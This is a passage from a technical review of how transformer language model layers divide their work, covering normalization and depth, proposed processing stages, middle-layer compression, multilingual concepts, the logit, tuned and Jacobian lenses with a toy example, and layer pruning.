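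Sun and colleagues prove only that the stream's variance grows with depth at a rate somewhere between linear and exponential. Their abstract goes further and describes the growth as exponential, and their argument for near-identity layers relies on the exponential end of that range.

A layer can still affect the prediction when its derivative is close to the identity. If a layer adds a fixed vector b, so that y = x + b, its derivative is exactly the identity, yet b could decide which word the model predicts. The derivative shows whether what a layer adds responds to small changes in its input. So the near-identity plots fit well with the skipping results, in which late layers affect the output without depending much on each other.

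To test whether normalization makes late layers matter less, Sun and colleagues trained two models with 130 million parameters that differed only in normalization. In the model with pre-layer normalization, removing most layers after the first did little harm. In the model with post-layer normalization, which rescales the stream after each addition, the late layers mattered most and the early ones least. *Mix-LN* (2024) had already reached the same conclusion from a similar comparison. This is good evidence that normalization affects which layers matter most in a small model. Returning to post-layer normalization, the older design, isn't practical because it trains unreliably. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, it failed completely at 250 million parameters and above, and *Mix-LN*'s mixture of the two designs failed from 350 million.

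### Whether the remedies put late layers to work

Sun and colleagues propose a fix called LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the rescaled input of layer l by 1/√l, counting layers from 1. The 64th layer, for example, receives an input one-eighth of the usual size. In their 130M-parameter model, the fix held the variance of the last layer's output to about 25, compared with as much as 175 without it.

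Sun and colleagues argue that the scaling helps late layers because slower growth of the stream lets them learn more during training. Any gain has to come from what the layers learn, since the scaling itself makes their inputs smaller. Suppose a layer's output shrinks in proportion to its input. In the simplified sum above, the 80th layer would then add a vector of length 0.11 to a stream of length 2.2, a relative contribution of 5%. Without the scaling, it would add a vector of length 1 to a stream of length 8.9, or 11%.

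At one billion parameters, the fix lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error derived from the loss, from 17.02 to 15.71. At seven billion, it lowered the loss from 2.69 to 2.50. But these gains could come from more stable training throughout the network rather than from the late layers in particular. The direct evidence about late layers comes from the 130M model. After the fix, removing its late layers did more damage, and neighboring layers became less alike.

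Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, using models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, and found the opposite. At both sizes, LayerNorm Scaling produced a lower depth score than ordinary training. This score, from Csordás and colleagues, is the average layer index weighted by each layer's effect on later tokens. When they decoded every layer with a tuned lens, the predictions also came to resemble the final ones at earlier layers than with ordinary training.

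The length of training may explain some of the disagreement. Sun and colleagues trained their 7B model on 20 billion tokens, about three per parameter, while Kapl and colleagues trained their 1.7B model on 400 billion, about 235 per parameter. An advantage that appears early in training could disappear by the end. The starting weights also matter, since Sun and colleagues warn that their method loses some of its effect when combined with a common way of scaling them.

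Kapl and colleagues had more success with a change to the training schedule. In a method called MIDAS, training starts with a shallow model and repeatedly inserts copies of its middle layers, which then diverge as training continues. Their own variant, LIDAS, chooses the layers to copy slightly differently. For the 1.7B models, before any additional training on math, they report these results:

| Training method | Loss on held-out text | Math word problems (%) | Synthetic reasoning tasks (%) | Depth score compared with ordinary training |
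|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.96 | 13.75 | 34.84 | – |
| LayerNorm Scaling | 1.97 | 11.0 | 44.38 | Lower |
| MIDAS | 1.97 | 16.07 | 40.88 | Higher |
| LIDAS | 1.96 | 18.59 | 47.34 | Higher |

On one synthetic task, tracking the values of variables, the ordinary model nearly reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models' accuracy kept improving up to the last layer. The grown models also use pre-layer normalization, so pre-layer normalization alone can't limit late layers to refining the prediction. How a model grows during training also matters.

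However, the table doesn't support a simple link between late-layer use and reasoning. LayerNorm Scaling lowered the depth score but still added almost ten points on the synthetic tasks, while doing worse on math word problems. The grown models used their late layers more than the ordinary model did, but they were no better at predicting held-out text, even though all four models were trained to predict text.

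*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) finds that models with pre-layer normalization use their layers less effectively as depth increases. *LayerRoPE* (2026) compares the LayerNorm Scaling fix with other training methods at depths of up to 512 layers. Ordinary pre-layer normalization kept improving up to 256 layers, but LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96, even with the learning rate tuned separately for each method and depth. The study's own method, which widens the residual stream instead of damping what layers add to it, had the lowest loss at every depth. That fits Csordás and colleagues' suggestion that width may be the bottleneck, because if late layers work independently, the residual stream has to hold everything they need at the same time.

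## The case that early, middle and late layers do different jobs

On the third view, the layers do different jobs in sequence. Early layers assemble words from fragments, middle layers build their meaning in context, and late layers turn the result into a specific next token. This view fits much of what Csordás and colleagues found about the second half of the network, but it conflicts with the common idea that representations become steadily more abstract up to the last layer.

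### Grammar before meaning in BERT

The view that early, middle and late layers do different jobs draws heavily on research on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019), researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to read properties of a sentence from BERT's internal states. They measured how much weight the probes gave each layer and how much accuracy improved as the probes were given more layers. On average, grammatical properties such as part of speech became readable in earlier layers than properties of meaning, such as who did what to whom.

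The order held only on average. In some sentences, BERT first identified who did what to whom, which then helped it determine a word's part of speech. *BERTnesia* (2021) reported that researchers still had no consensus on where BERT represents meaning. Some had found it spread evenly across the layers, and others had found it in the last layer. BERT uses the whole sentence to fill in missing words, so its layers may divide the work differently from those of a model that predicts the next token.

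### Four proposed stages

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed division of layers in next-token models. The team studied 16 models from five families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, they skipped one layer at a time and, in a separate test, swapped each pair of neighboring layers. The altered models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy at picking the top token, but the damage was very uneven.

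Skipping or swapping the first layer made every model spread its probability thinly over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, though GPT-2's predictions mostly stayed the same. In the middle, swapping two neighboring layers did less harm than skipping one, so some layers can apparently run in either order. The first and last layers evidently differ from the middle ones. But the damage alone doesn't show what the first layer does, because every later layer was trained on its output and would fail without it, whatever its job was.

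Lad and colleagues call the first stage detokenization. A word like "shenanigans" can take up four tokens, and the model has to combine them before it can treat them as one word. Each layer's attention part is made up of separate units called heads, and the researchers found one in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B that carries information from a word's earlier tokens to its last one. Random sequences of tokens didn't produce the same pattern. Attention also concentrates more on nearby tokens in early layers than in later ones.

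There is now causal evidence for this stage as well. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used activation patching to trace how Llama 2 7B assembles English words. They located the process in layer 1, so the stage is very short, at least in this model. Attention sends a signal from the earlier fragments to the last one, passing it from fragment to fragment if necessary, and the feed-forward part combines that signal with the last fragment's own vector. A probe that read only early layers distinguished successful assembly from failure with a score of 0.94 to 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) also concludes that this assembly is a core process in language models.

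In the second stage, feature engineering, the model builds representations of what words mean in context. Lad and colleagues trained probes to detect whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell. Predictions decoded with the logit lens remained very uncertain until about the midpoint. The researchers conclude that the model has represented the meanings by then but has not yet used them to predict a word.

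The evidence here is weaker than the evidence for word assembly. A probe can find information that the model never uses. Some of the uncertainty could also come from the logit lens, which often fails on early layers.

The third stage, prediction ensembling, begins around the midpoint. To see what individual neurons in the feed-forward parts do to the prediction, the researchers multiplied each neuron's output weights w by the model's output matrix W:

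effect = w · W

The result is one value per token, showing how much the neuron raises or lowers that token's logit when active. A prediction neuron has values near zero for most tokens and large positive values for a few, while a suppression neuron has large negative values for a few. In all 16 models, prediction neurons began to appear around the middle layers and became more common until about 85% of the way through the model. The decoded prediction approached the final one fastest in the layers where prediction neurons were most common.

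Lad and colleagues think that many prediction neurons contribute to each prediction, which would explain why removing one layer does so little harm. To test this, they trained probes to predict from neuron activations in GPT-2 XL whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes on the best single neurons, which were suppression neurons, did about as well as the model itself. Probes on groups of prediction neurons did better than a probe on any single neuron. This result is compatible with their idea, but a probe with several useful inputs will usually beat a probe with one, whether or not the model combines those inputs in the same way.

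In the last tenth of the network, suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons, and the feed-forward parts make their largest additions to the residual stream. Lad and colleagues call this stage residual sharpening, because they think the model is removing leftover features and unlikely candidates for the next token. They tested the idea by running each layer in a block of five twice. Repeating blocks from the second half made the final prediction more certain, and repeating layers at 80–90% of the depth also improved benchmark scores. The better scores suggest that the extra certainty went to correct answers more often than to wrong ones.

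The last two stages of the four-stage account together cover roughly what Csordás and colleagues call refinement. The account splits refinement into promoting some tokens and suppressing others, and it also specifies what the first half of the network does.

### Which layers represent meaning best

If abstraction increased through every layer, the last layer should give the best summary of what a text means. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested this by turning the internal states at each layer into embeddings, vectors that each represent a whole text. They used these embeddings for 32 tasks, such as sorting bank customers' questions by topic and grouping scientific papers by field. Their models included Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba, which isn't a transformer.

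In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average advantage ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. Part of this advantage comes from selection, since the best of 20 or 30 layers will tend to beat any particular layer by chance. But chance alone wouldn't explain why the best layer was often near the middle, and 16% is a large gap.

Comparing language models with image models gives better evidence about the cause. Accuracy rose up to the last layer in four image transformers, but peaked in the middle layers of a fifth, AIM, which learned to predict an image patch by patch, much as a language model predicts text token by token. Skean and colleagues conclude that the training goal matters more than the kind of data. A late layer can hold the most useful general representation, but it tends not to when the model has to predict the next small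 piece of its input.

*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of getting answers from each layer on the same multiple-choice questions. With a probe trained at every layer, accuracy peaked between 25% and 75% of the depth and then declined. With the logit lens, accuracy in the larger models stayed flat until 40–60% of the depth and then rose sharply. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the probes were trained for the task and the lens wasn't trained at all. But that difference can't explain why the probes got worse in late layers. Information about the answer had become harder for a simple classifier to read there, even as the model's own answers were improving.

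### Compression in the middle layers

Skean and colleagues also found that the token vectors in a text become much less varied in the middle of many models. Their main measure is a form of entropy. They write the vectors of all the tokens in a text as the rows of a matrix Z, compute the eigenvalues λᵢ of ZZᵀ, and divide each by their total to get shares pᵢ. In its simplest version the entropy is

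S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Each share is the fraction of the vectors' total squared length that lies along one main direction. If ten tokens have vectors of length 1, all perpendicular to each other, each share is one-tenth and S is about 2.3. If all ten vectors point the same way, S is zero.

In Pythia, S drops steeply in the middle layers and recovers in later ones. The drop is deeper in larger models and grows during training. S drops little in BERT, and its curve is flatter in Mamba than in Pythia. Skean and colleagues interpret the drop as the middle layers filtering out noise and keeping what matters, which would be a natural sign of abstraction.

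Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found a much simpler cause. In the middle layers of most models they tested, the vector of the first token, usually a marker for the beginning of the text, becomes enormous. In six models its length grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Let c be the first token's squared length divided by the total squared length of all the others, and let α, which runs from 0 to 1, measure how closely the others line up with it. The researchers prove that the largest share satisfies

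p₁ ≥ (c + α) / (c + 1)

Suppose the first of the ten perpendicular vectors grows from length 1 to 30. Then c is 900/9, or 100, so at least 99% of the total lies in one direction even with α at zero. The entropy falls from 2.3 to about 0.08, although the other nine vectors haven't changed.

An intervention on Llama 3 8B supports this explanation. Removing what the first layer's feed-forward part adds to the first token kept that token's vector about as long as the others, and the entropy settled near 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. So low entropy in the middle layers is poor evidence that a model has condensed the meaning of a text. Low entropy isn't necessary for good embeddings either, since BERT's middle layers also give better embeddings than its last layer, with hardly any compression.

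The enormous vector may still affect how information moves. Many attention heads put much of their attention on the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. A head copies almost nothing from that token, so attending to it has little effect. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues use this to propose three phases. In the first 20% of the layers, attention mixes information broadly across tokens. From 20% to 85%, sinks halt the mixing and the model works on compressed states. In the last 15%, the other tokens' vectors grow to a size comparable to the enormous one, and attention shifts to sharp patterns, such as looking only at the previous token, which the researchers think help refine the prediction.

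"Halt" is probably too strong a word for what happens to mixing. In the paper's main measurements, a head counts as a sink if it gives the first token at least 30% of its attention on average, so a layer in which every head is a sink could still give most of its attention to other tokens. A separate measure of how widely heads spread their attention does fall sharply when the first token's vector grows, which is better evidence that mixing decreases.

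### Shared meaning in the middle, particular words at the end

Experiments with several languages test abstraction more directly, because the same idea can appear in completely different words. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English, prompts with one obvious next word, such as a request to translate the French "fleur" into Chinese. At each layer, they used the logit lens to read the probability of the correct Chinese word, "花", and of its English equivalent, "flower".

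In the 80-layer version, neither the English word nor the Chinese word had any noticeable probability in layers 1 to 40. The decoded prediction had an entropy of about 14 bits, close to the 15 bits of a uniform guess over the whole vocabulary. In layers 41 to 70 the entropy fell to 1–2 bits, and the English word dominated. The Chinese word overtook it only in layers 71 to 80. French, German and Russian gave similar results.

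Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers represent concepts, which lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because the model saw so much English. This explanation is more careful than saying that the model thinks in English and translates at the end. The researchers measured how much of the internal state lies in directions that affect the output scores, on a scale where a typical token's own output vector scores 100%. The state scored only about 20% until layer 70, then rose to 30%, so most of the middle state was invisible to the lens.

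Activation patching gives further support. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) copied the last token's state from a German-to-Italian translation prompt into a French-to-Chinese prompt about a different word, then measured which word the model produced and in which language. According to *LangFIR* (2026), the experiments showed that concept and language information can be separated. If the middle layers held only finished words, patching would always transfer both together.

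Later studies disagree about whether the early layers are language-specific. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found language-specific features in the early layers of Llama 3.2 1B, language-neutral meaning in the middle and language-specific features again at the end. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) found that information about language is concentrated in layers 16 to 32 of the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B, and described the early layers as language-neutral. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) gives "Everywhere" as the answer in its full title.

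The middle layers must still carry information about which language is in use, because a model without it couldn't answer in that language. In the *CLaS-Bench* measurements, a probe could identify the language with more than 99% accuracy from layer 14 onward. "Language-neutral" can therefore only mean that the part of the state representing the concept is similar across languages. With that qualification, most of this work supports the last step, in which late layers turn shared meaning into words of one language. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) describes the same picture in its review of recent research. If this picture is right, layer 75 of Llama 2 70B is less abstract than layer 55.

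### Whether the stages hold across models and tasks

The proposed divisions agree only in part:

| Account | Jobs, by position in the stack | Main evidence for the boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| Lad and colleagues | Word assembly (first few layers), features (to about 50%), candidate predictions (about 50–90%), sharpening (last 10%) | Layer skipping, probes, neuron counts |
| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | Mixing (0–20%), compression (20–85%), refinement (85–100%) | Size of the first token's vector |
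| Wendler and colleagues | Input features (0–50%), concepts (50–88%), words of the output language (last 12%) | Logit lens on Llama 2 70B |

All three accounts include a change in roughly the last 10–15% of the layers. Two include another at the midpoint, which falls inside a single phase in the compression account. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that generation improves mostly in the later part of that phase, but they don't count that part as a separate phase because the first token's vector doesn't change there. The number of stages therefore depends partly on what researchers choose to measure. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) makes a similar point about the field, where some studies compare probes and others compare blocks of layers or geometric properties.

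The view would be hard to defend if the stages occurred at different layers for different tasks. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report that compression always starts at the same layer in a given model, such as layer 5 in Pythia 410M, whether the text is math, code or prose. But the layer had to be the same, because the first token can't attend to anything after it, so its vector is identical in all texts that begin with the same marker.

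Other results vary with the input. When Wendler and colleagues asked Llama 2 to repeat a Chinese word, the probability of the Chinese word rose alongside that of its English version instead of after it. They suggest that the detour through English is weaker when a word has its own token, as all their Chinese test words did. Lad and colleagues also warn that their stages are averages, that several can occur in one layer, and that individual tokens may take different paths.

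Differences between model families are another problem. The better-performing models in Microsoft's Phi family have five to eight times GPT-2's density of prediction and suppression neurons. Swapping layers in the second half of the network made attention outputs more alike in GPT-2 but less alike in Pythia. Gemma 7B starts with long vectors for every token and compresses by shrinking all but the first token's vector. These models could still be doing the same jobs in different ways. Qwen 3 32B is harder to reconcile with the compression account, which puts broad mixing at the start, because Csordás and colleagues found that the model hardly builds on its results at earlier tokens until around layer 40.

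Swapping neighboring layers is a weak test of whether the order of the stages matters, because neighbors usually belong to the same stage. A stronger test would compare two swaps across the same distance, one between a feature-building layer in the first half of the model and a prediction-forming layer in the second, and the other between two layers within one stage. If the stages are real, the first swap should do much more damage.

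## What decoding a middle layer shows

All three views rely on predictions decoded from middle layers, but these predictions can mislead. Decoding can miss an answer that a layer already contains, which makes the later layers seem to do more computation than they do. It can also produce an answer that the model hasn't computed yet, which makes the later layers seem to do nothing.

### The logit lens in GPT-2

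In the examples in *interpreting GPT*, decoded predictions usually improved from layer to layer. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense, slightly later ones gave words of the right part of speech, and then the guesses became more sensible. After "GPT-3, an", for example, early guesses included "enormous" and "massive". By the middle of the network, the word GPT-2 would finally choose was usually among the leading candidates, though not necessarily first.

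nostalgebraist had expected early layers to decode to the token the model had just read, with a gradual shift toward the next one. Instead, the current token almost never appeared as the top guess. After a single layer, the decoded prediction already looked more like the final one than like the input. The current token hadn't vanished, though. It often ranked in the hundreds or thousands, ahead of most of the vocabulary, and the rare word "plasma" stayed especially visible where it first appeared, perhaps so that the model could copy it later. nostalgebraist cautioned that the states probably hold other information that token scores can't reveal.

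### Where the logit lens fails

The logit lens works better on GPT-2 than on some other models. Belrose and colleagues found in 2023 that in BLOOM and OPT-125M, two open models from 2022, the lens's top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers. In their example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21.

They also measured the lens's bias. Over a large sample of text, they averaged the probability that each token received at a given layer, q̄(v), and in the final output, p̄(v), and compared the two:

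bias = Σ p̄(v) · log₂[p̄(v) / q̄(v)]

Much of the change the lens shows between layers in GPT-Neo-2.7B is a correction that has little to do with the particular text. If the lens showed a forecast that later layers revise in light of new evidence, you shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the revision without reading the text, and the bias should be close to zero. It was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers, which gives a token, in the geometric average, only a sixteenth to a thirty-second of its proper share of probability. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B are only 0.0068 bits apart, despite the models' difference in size.

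One cause is that the logit lens leaves out whatever the remaining layers add. Suppose the last ten layers add the same vector for every text. The earlier layers can depend on that addition, but the lens decodes their states without it, so every decoding has the same error.

Another cause is representational drift, in which different layers represent the same feature in different directions. Belrose and colleagues measured this drift by comparing the layers' covariance matrices, which record how the coordinates of the residual stream vary together. In Pythia 12B, two coordinates with enormous variance appeared at layer 4 and dominated the comparison. Once the researchers removed them, similarity declined smoothly as layers got farther apart. The final layer often differed sharply from those just before it. This is a problem for a method that decodes every layer with the final layer's output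 matrix.

### How the tuned lens corrects these faults

Belrose and colleagues filled in the missing contribution of the later layers with a learned constant, the offset b(l), which stands for what those layers usually add. To deal with drift, they also multiplied the state by a learned matrix A(l) that translates layer l's coordinates into the final layer's. The result is the tuned lens:

p(l) = softmax(Norm(h(l) · A(l) + b(l)) · W)

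Training starts from the plain logit lens and adjusts A(l) and b(l) to minimize the KL divergence between the model's final prediction and the decoded one, while the model's weights stay fixed. Because the target is the model's output rather than the correct next word, learning facts that the model doesn't know wouldn't reduce the loss. Keeping the original output matrix W keeps the lens small. For the largest GPT-2, each layer's A(l) has about 2.6 million entries, while a new output matrix would have about 80 million.

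The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens, and its predictions had lower perplexity across models of up to 20 billion parameters. A lens trained for one layer also worked fairly well on nearby layers. It did worse when the two layers' covariance matrices were less similar (a rank correlation of −0.78), which supports the drift explanation.

The researchers ran two causal tests of whether the lens relies on features that the model also uses. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they searched for the directions in the residual stream that most affected the lens, erased each one by setting it to its average value, and measured how much the lens's prediction and the model's output changed. The two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89, and the researchers found no direction that was important for the lens but not for the model. In Pythia 160M, they replaced the values along the ten most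 influential directions with values from another text. The decoded prediction and the model's output tended to shift toward the same words, especially in later layers. The agreement was somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

### One answer, two dates

A toy model shows how much the choice of lens can matter. It has six layers, numbered from 1, and answers yes or no. Its residual stream has two coordinates, (x, y), but the output matrix reads only x:

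logit(yes) = x  and  logit(no) = −x

Leaving out the rescaling step, softmax gives

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2x))

The state starts at (0, 0). Layer 2 works out the answer and records it on y, adding (0, 2) for yes or (0, −2) for no. Layer 6 copies y onto x. The other layers add nothing. When the answer is yes, the two lenses give these probabilities:

| After layer | State (x, y) | P(yes), logit lens | P(yes), tuned lens |
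|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | (0, 2) | 50% | 98% |
| 3, 4 and 5 | (0, 2) | 50% | 98% |
| 6 | (2, 2) | 98% | 98% |

The logit lens shows an even split until layer 6, so the settling layer is 6. But layers 3 to 5 did nothing, and layer 6 only copied a number, so it would be wrong to take the late settling as a sign that the model worked on the question throughout. The deep-thinking ratio would be misleading in the same way, because it uses the uncorrected lens.

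The tuned lens learns to add y to x at layers 2 to 5, which turns (0, 2) into the final state, (2, 2). It correctly gives 2 as the settling layer. At layer 1, the state is the same for every question, so the lens can only make a constant prediction, set by its offset. If both answers are equally common, the best constant prediction is 50% for each.

That constant offset becomes a problem when one answer is more common than the other. If 80% of the answers are yes, the best constant prediction for "yes" is the average of its final probabilities, 0.8 × 98.2% + 0.2 × 1.8%, or about 79%. The lens would then rank "yes" first after layer 1, before the model had worked out any answer, and every yes would seem to settle immediately. The offset may also have helped words like "the" rank high in early layers in the results of Gupta and colleagues.

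*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compares several lenses on a large model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and reports evidence of this effect. In the first third of the network, the tuned lens predicted the output better than the logit lens only because of its offset, which is the same for every text. When the researchers removed the offset, the two readouts became almost identical.

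*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) gives a real counterpart to the toy model by tracing how a model completes a phrase about the "best of times" with "worst". Under the logit lens, the parts of the network responsible seemed to start working at layer 9. Under the tuned lens, they were readable from layer 3, where a feed-forward unit already promoted "worst". Correcting the lens therefore moved the visible start of the work six layers earlier, but "worst" still became the model's top guess only in layers 9 to 11.

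### When the lens finds the answer before the model

The same numbers can also describe a model in which layer 2 records which country the text is about, with y = 2 for France and y = −2 for Japan, and layer 6 looks up the capital. France always goes with Paris in this toy example, so the tuned lens learns the same correction as before and gives Paris 98% after layer 2. The settling layer is 2 again, even though the model doesn't look up the capital until layer 6, because the lens does the lookup itself.

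The causal checks from 2023 wouldn't expose this error. Erasing y would change both the decoded prediction and the model's output, because the model depends on the country. Training the lens on the model's own output doesn't prevent the error either. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) argues that such a lens can't learn anything beyond what the model has already computed. That is true of the forward pass as a whole, since the training target comes from the last layer, but not of the middle layer that the lens is decoding.

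The lens applies only one fixed matrix and one offset, which limits what it can compute. Suppose the answer is yes when two recorded features have the same sign, and no otherwise. No such map gets all four combinations of signs right, so the lens can't reliably decode the answer until some layer has combined the features. The lens is most likely to compute an answer that the model hasn't yet computed when the answer depends on a simple association, such as the one between a country and its capital.

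Gurnee and colleagues think the tuned lens makes this error in practice. On one prompt, Sonnet 4.5 had to identify Mars before it could answer "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network onward. The logit lens showed both "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but only meaningless fragments before 58%. The researchers suggest that the tuned lens predicts what kind of word is coming and then outputs the most likely word of that kind. The early "red" could be real, but that is less likely because another readout, described below, also showed "Mars" before "red".

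Predictions decoded with the tuned lens don't always match the model's output, however. Belrose and colleagues gave three small models prompts whose worked examples had wrong labels. The accuracy of the decoded answers peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the final layer. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* similarly reports that, for sequences from random processes with known probabilities, predictions decoded from early to middle layers were closer to those probabilities than the model's output was. If the lens had only approximated the model's output, its predictions probably wouldn't have been more accurate than that output.

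### How lenses perform on recent models

The tuned lens results of 2023 came from models much smaller than today's. Gurnee and colleagues propose a different correction for large models, the Jacobian lens or J-lens:

readout(l) = softmax(Norm(h(l) · J(l)) · W)

The matrix J(l) describes how a small change in each coordinate at layer l changes each coordinate of the final state, both at the current token and at later ones. The researchers computed it by averaging these effects over 1,000 texts.

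*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, explains why the J-lens should behave differently from the tuned lens. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's output, so it finds words that tend to go with a state, including words that later layers have yet to compute. The J-lens instead estimates which words the model would become more likely to produce if a feature were slightly stronger. In the country example, strengthening "France" would make "Paris" more likely in a text about capitals, but "French" or "France" more likely in other texts. Averaged over many texts, the readout should show the country more often than the capital.

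Gurnee and colleagues tested this on six sets of prompts that required a known intermediate idea that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. The J-lens recovered these ideas best on all six, and the tuned lens did worse than the logit lens. But the tuned lens was best at matching the model's next-token prediction at every depth, and the J-lens was worst through most of the network. So the J-lens would be a poor tool for measuring settling layers. It is meant to find ideas that the model might put into words at some point. The review attributes most of its advantage over the logit lens to including later tokens.

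Other researchers have had mixed results with the J-lens. The reviewer and two collaborators tried the tests on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They reproduced the results for prompts in other languages and for misspelled words, but not those for poetry or arithmetic. They suspect that their own test questions or the weaker model caused the failures, and they expect the J-lens to produce many false positives. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports that the J-lens found only slightly more suppressed words in Minerva-7B than the logit lens did. Between 61% and 94% of the model's depth, for example, the J-lens found 25 and the logit lens found 21.

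The plain logit lens still works well near the output. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested whether it could recover a sum that DeepSeek V3 computed over a run of filler tokens. When the model answered correctly, the logit lens found the sum 88.5% of the time and the J-lens 88.1%. But both did best one layer before the output, where the two lenses are nearly identical, so the result is weak evidence about the middle of the network.

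The choice between the logit lens and the tuned lens hardly matters for some purposes. *LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) trained classifiers to predict from a model's decoded layers whether its answer to a trivia question was correct. For Llama 3 8B, accuracy was 78.2% with the logit lens and 77.9% with the tuned lens. A classifier can probably learn to allow for a lens's regular distortions. But those distortions can shift a settling layer, because it depends directly on where the decoded prediction crosses a threshold.

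An unreadable result in an early layer is weak evidence that nothing is there. Gurnee and colleagues got mostly noise from the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, and they say they can't tell whether those layers lack ideas the model could put into words or the lens fails to read them. *U-Space* (2026) describes a newer variant, the R-Lens, that reads early layers more cleanly, so at least some of the noise probably comes from the method.

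Image inputs provide a clearer case. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) studied 15 models that pass pieces of an image through a language model. The logit lens gave an interpretable description for only 24% of the image tokens, averaged over all layers. Comparing the same states with the internal states of words in real sentences raised the figure to 68%, so the states contained information that couldn't be decoded with the output matrix.

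### Decodable, present, used and computed

When researchers say that a layer "knows" the answer, they may be making any of four claims, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | What it means | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A readout can predict the answer from the layer's state | Accurate readouts that beat a suitable control |
| Present | The state represents the answer itself, not just clues to it | Readouts that still work when the usual clues change |
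| Used | What the model does next depends on that representation | Erasing or swapping it changes the output as expected |
| Computed here | This layer produced the answer | The answer is missing from the layer's inputs, and the layer's own output supplies it |

In the yes-or-no toy model, the first three claims are all true of the answer after layer 4, even though layer 2 computed it. In the version with countries, the capital can be decoded after layer 4, but none of the other claims is true of it.

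Convergence curves and settling layers are evidence that an answer is decodable, but even this claim needs a control. *MicroLens* (2026) tests whether a model's answer is readable before it writes any reasoning, counting a success if the answer ranks first at any layer of any earlier token. Some words will rank first by chance in such a broad search, so the study repeated it for a plausible wrong answer. On questions that required recalling facts, the logit lens found the right answer in 89% of the cases that the model got right, and the wrong one in at most 5%. On puzzles, it found the right answer in only 7%, no more often than the wrong one. The model apparently reached those answers while writing out its reasoning.

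To show that an idea is present, researchers can vary the clues that lead to it. Gurnee and colleagues averaged Sonnet 4.5's states over prompts that implied the same idea, such as China, through different clues and asked different questions about it. Because the clues and questions varied, the states are unlikely to share one particular clue or answer. They then took the small part of that average that the J-lens can read and swapped it for the corresponding part for another idea. The model's answer changed to match the new idea in 61% of 90 prompts, which is evidence that the model also used the idea.

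An idea can be present without being used for a particular task. In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read passages in Spanish, and the J-lens showed the word "Spanish" at similar rates whatever the model had to do next. The researchers then replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked for the language of the passage, the model answered French, and when they asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so it must have relied on some other representation of the language for that task.

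A model can also use information that a decoder doesn't show. When Sonnet 4.5 continued text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length. Yet no numbers appeared in the J-lens until the researchers asked how long a line was. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in image transformers that count objects. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from the tokens showing the objects, but patching those tokens no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching them changed the answer even though the probe recovered little about the count.

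The hardest claim to establish is that a layer computed the answer. A readout can jump suddenly at a layer that only copies, as the logit lens does at layer 6 of the toy model. In a real transformer, attention may also have brought in a finished answer from another token. Activation patching can separate these possibilities by testing attention and feed-forward outputs one at a time, as Busigin and Pinter did for word assembly. Skipping a whole layer is a cruder test because it removes everything the layer does.

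## What happens when layers are removed or reordered

*The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues, 2024) reports that removing up to about half the layers of some models, mostly late ones, caused little loss on MMLU. *ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports much the same after removing a quarter. These results are evidence against the idea that late layers do the hardest part of every answer. But models shortened in this way often get simple sums wrong, so at least some of the removed layers must have been useful.

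### How researchers choose the layers

Layer pruning deletes whole layers and passes the residual stream straight across the gap. Researchers usually look for layers whose output closely resembles their input, because deleting those changes the stream least. Men and colleagues measure the resemblance with a score called Block Influence:

BI(l) = 1 − average of [h(l) · h(l+1)] / (‖h(l)‖ ‖h(l+1)‖)

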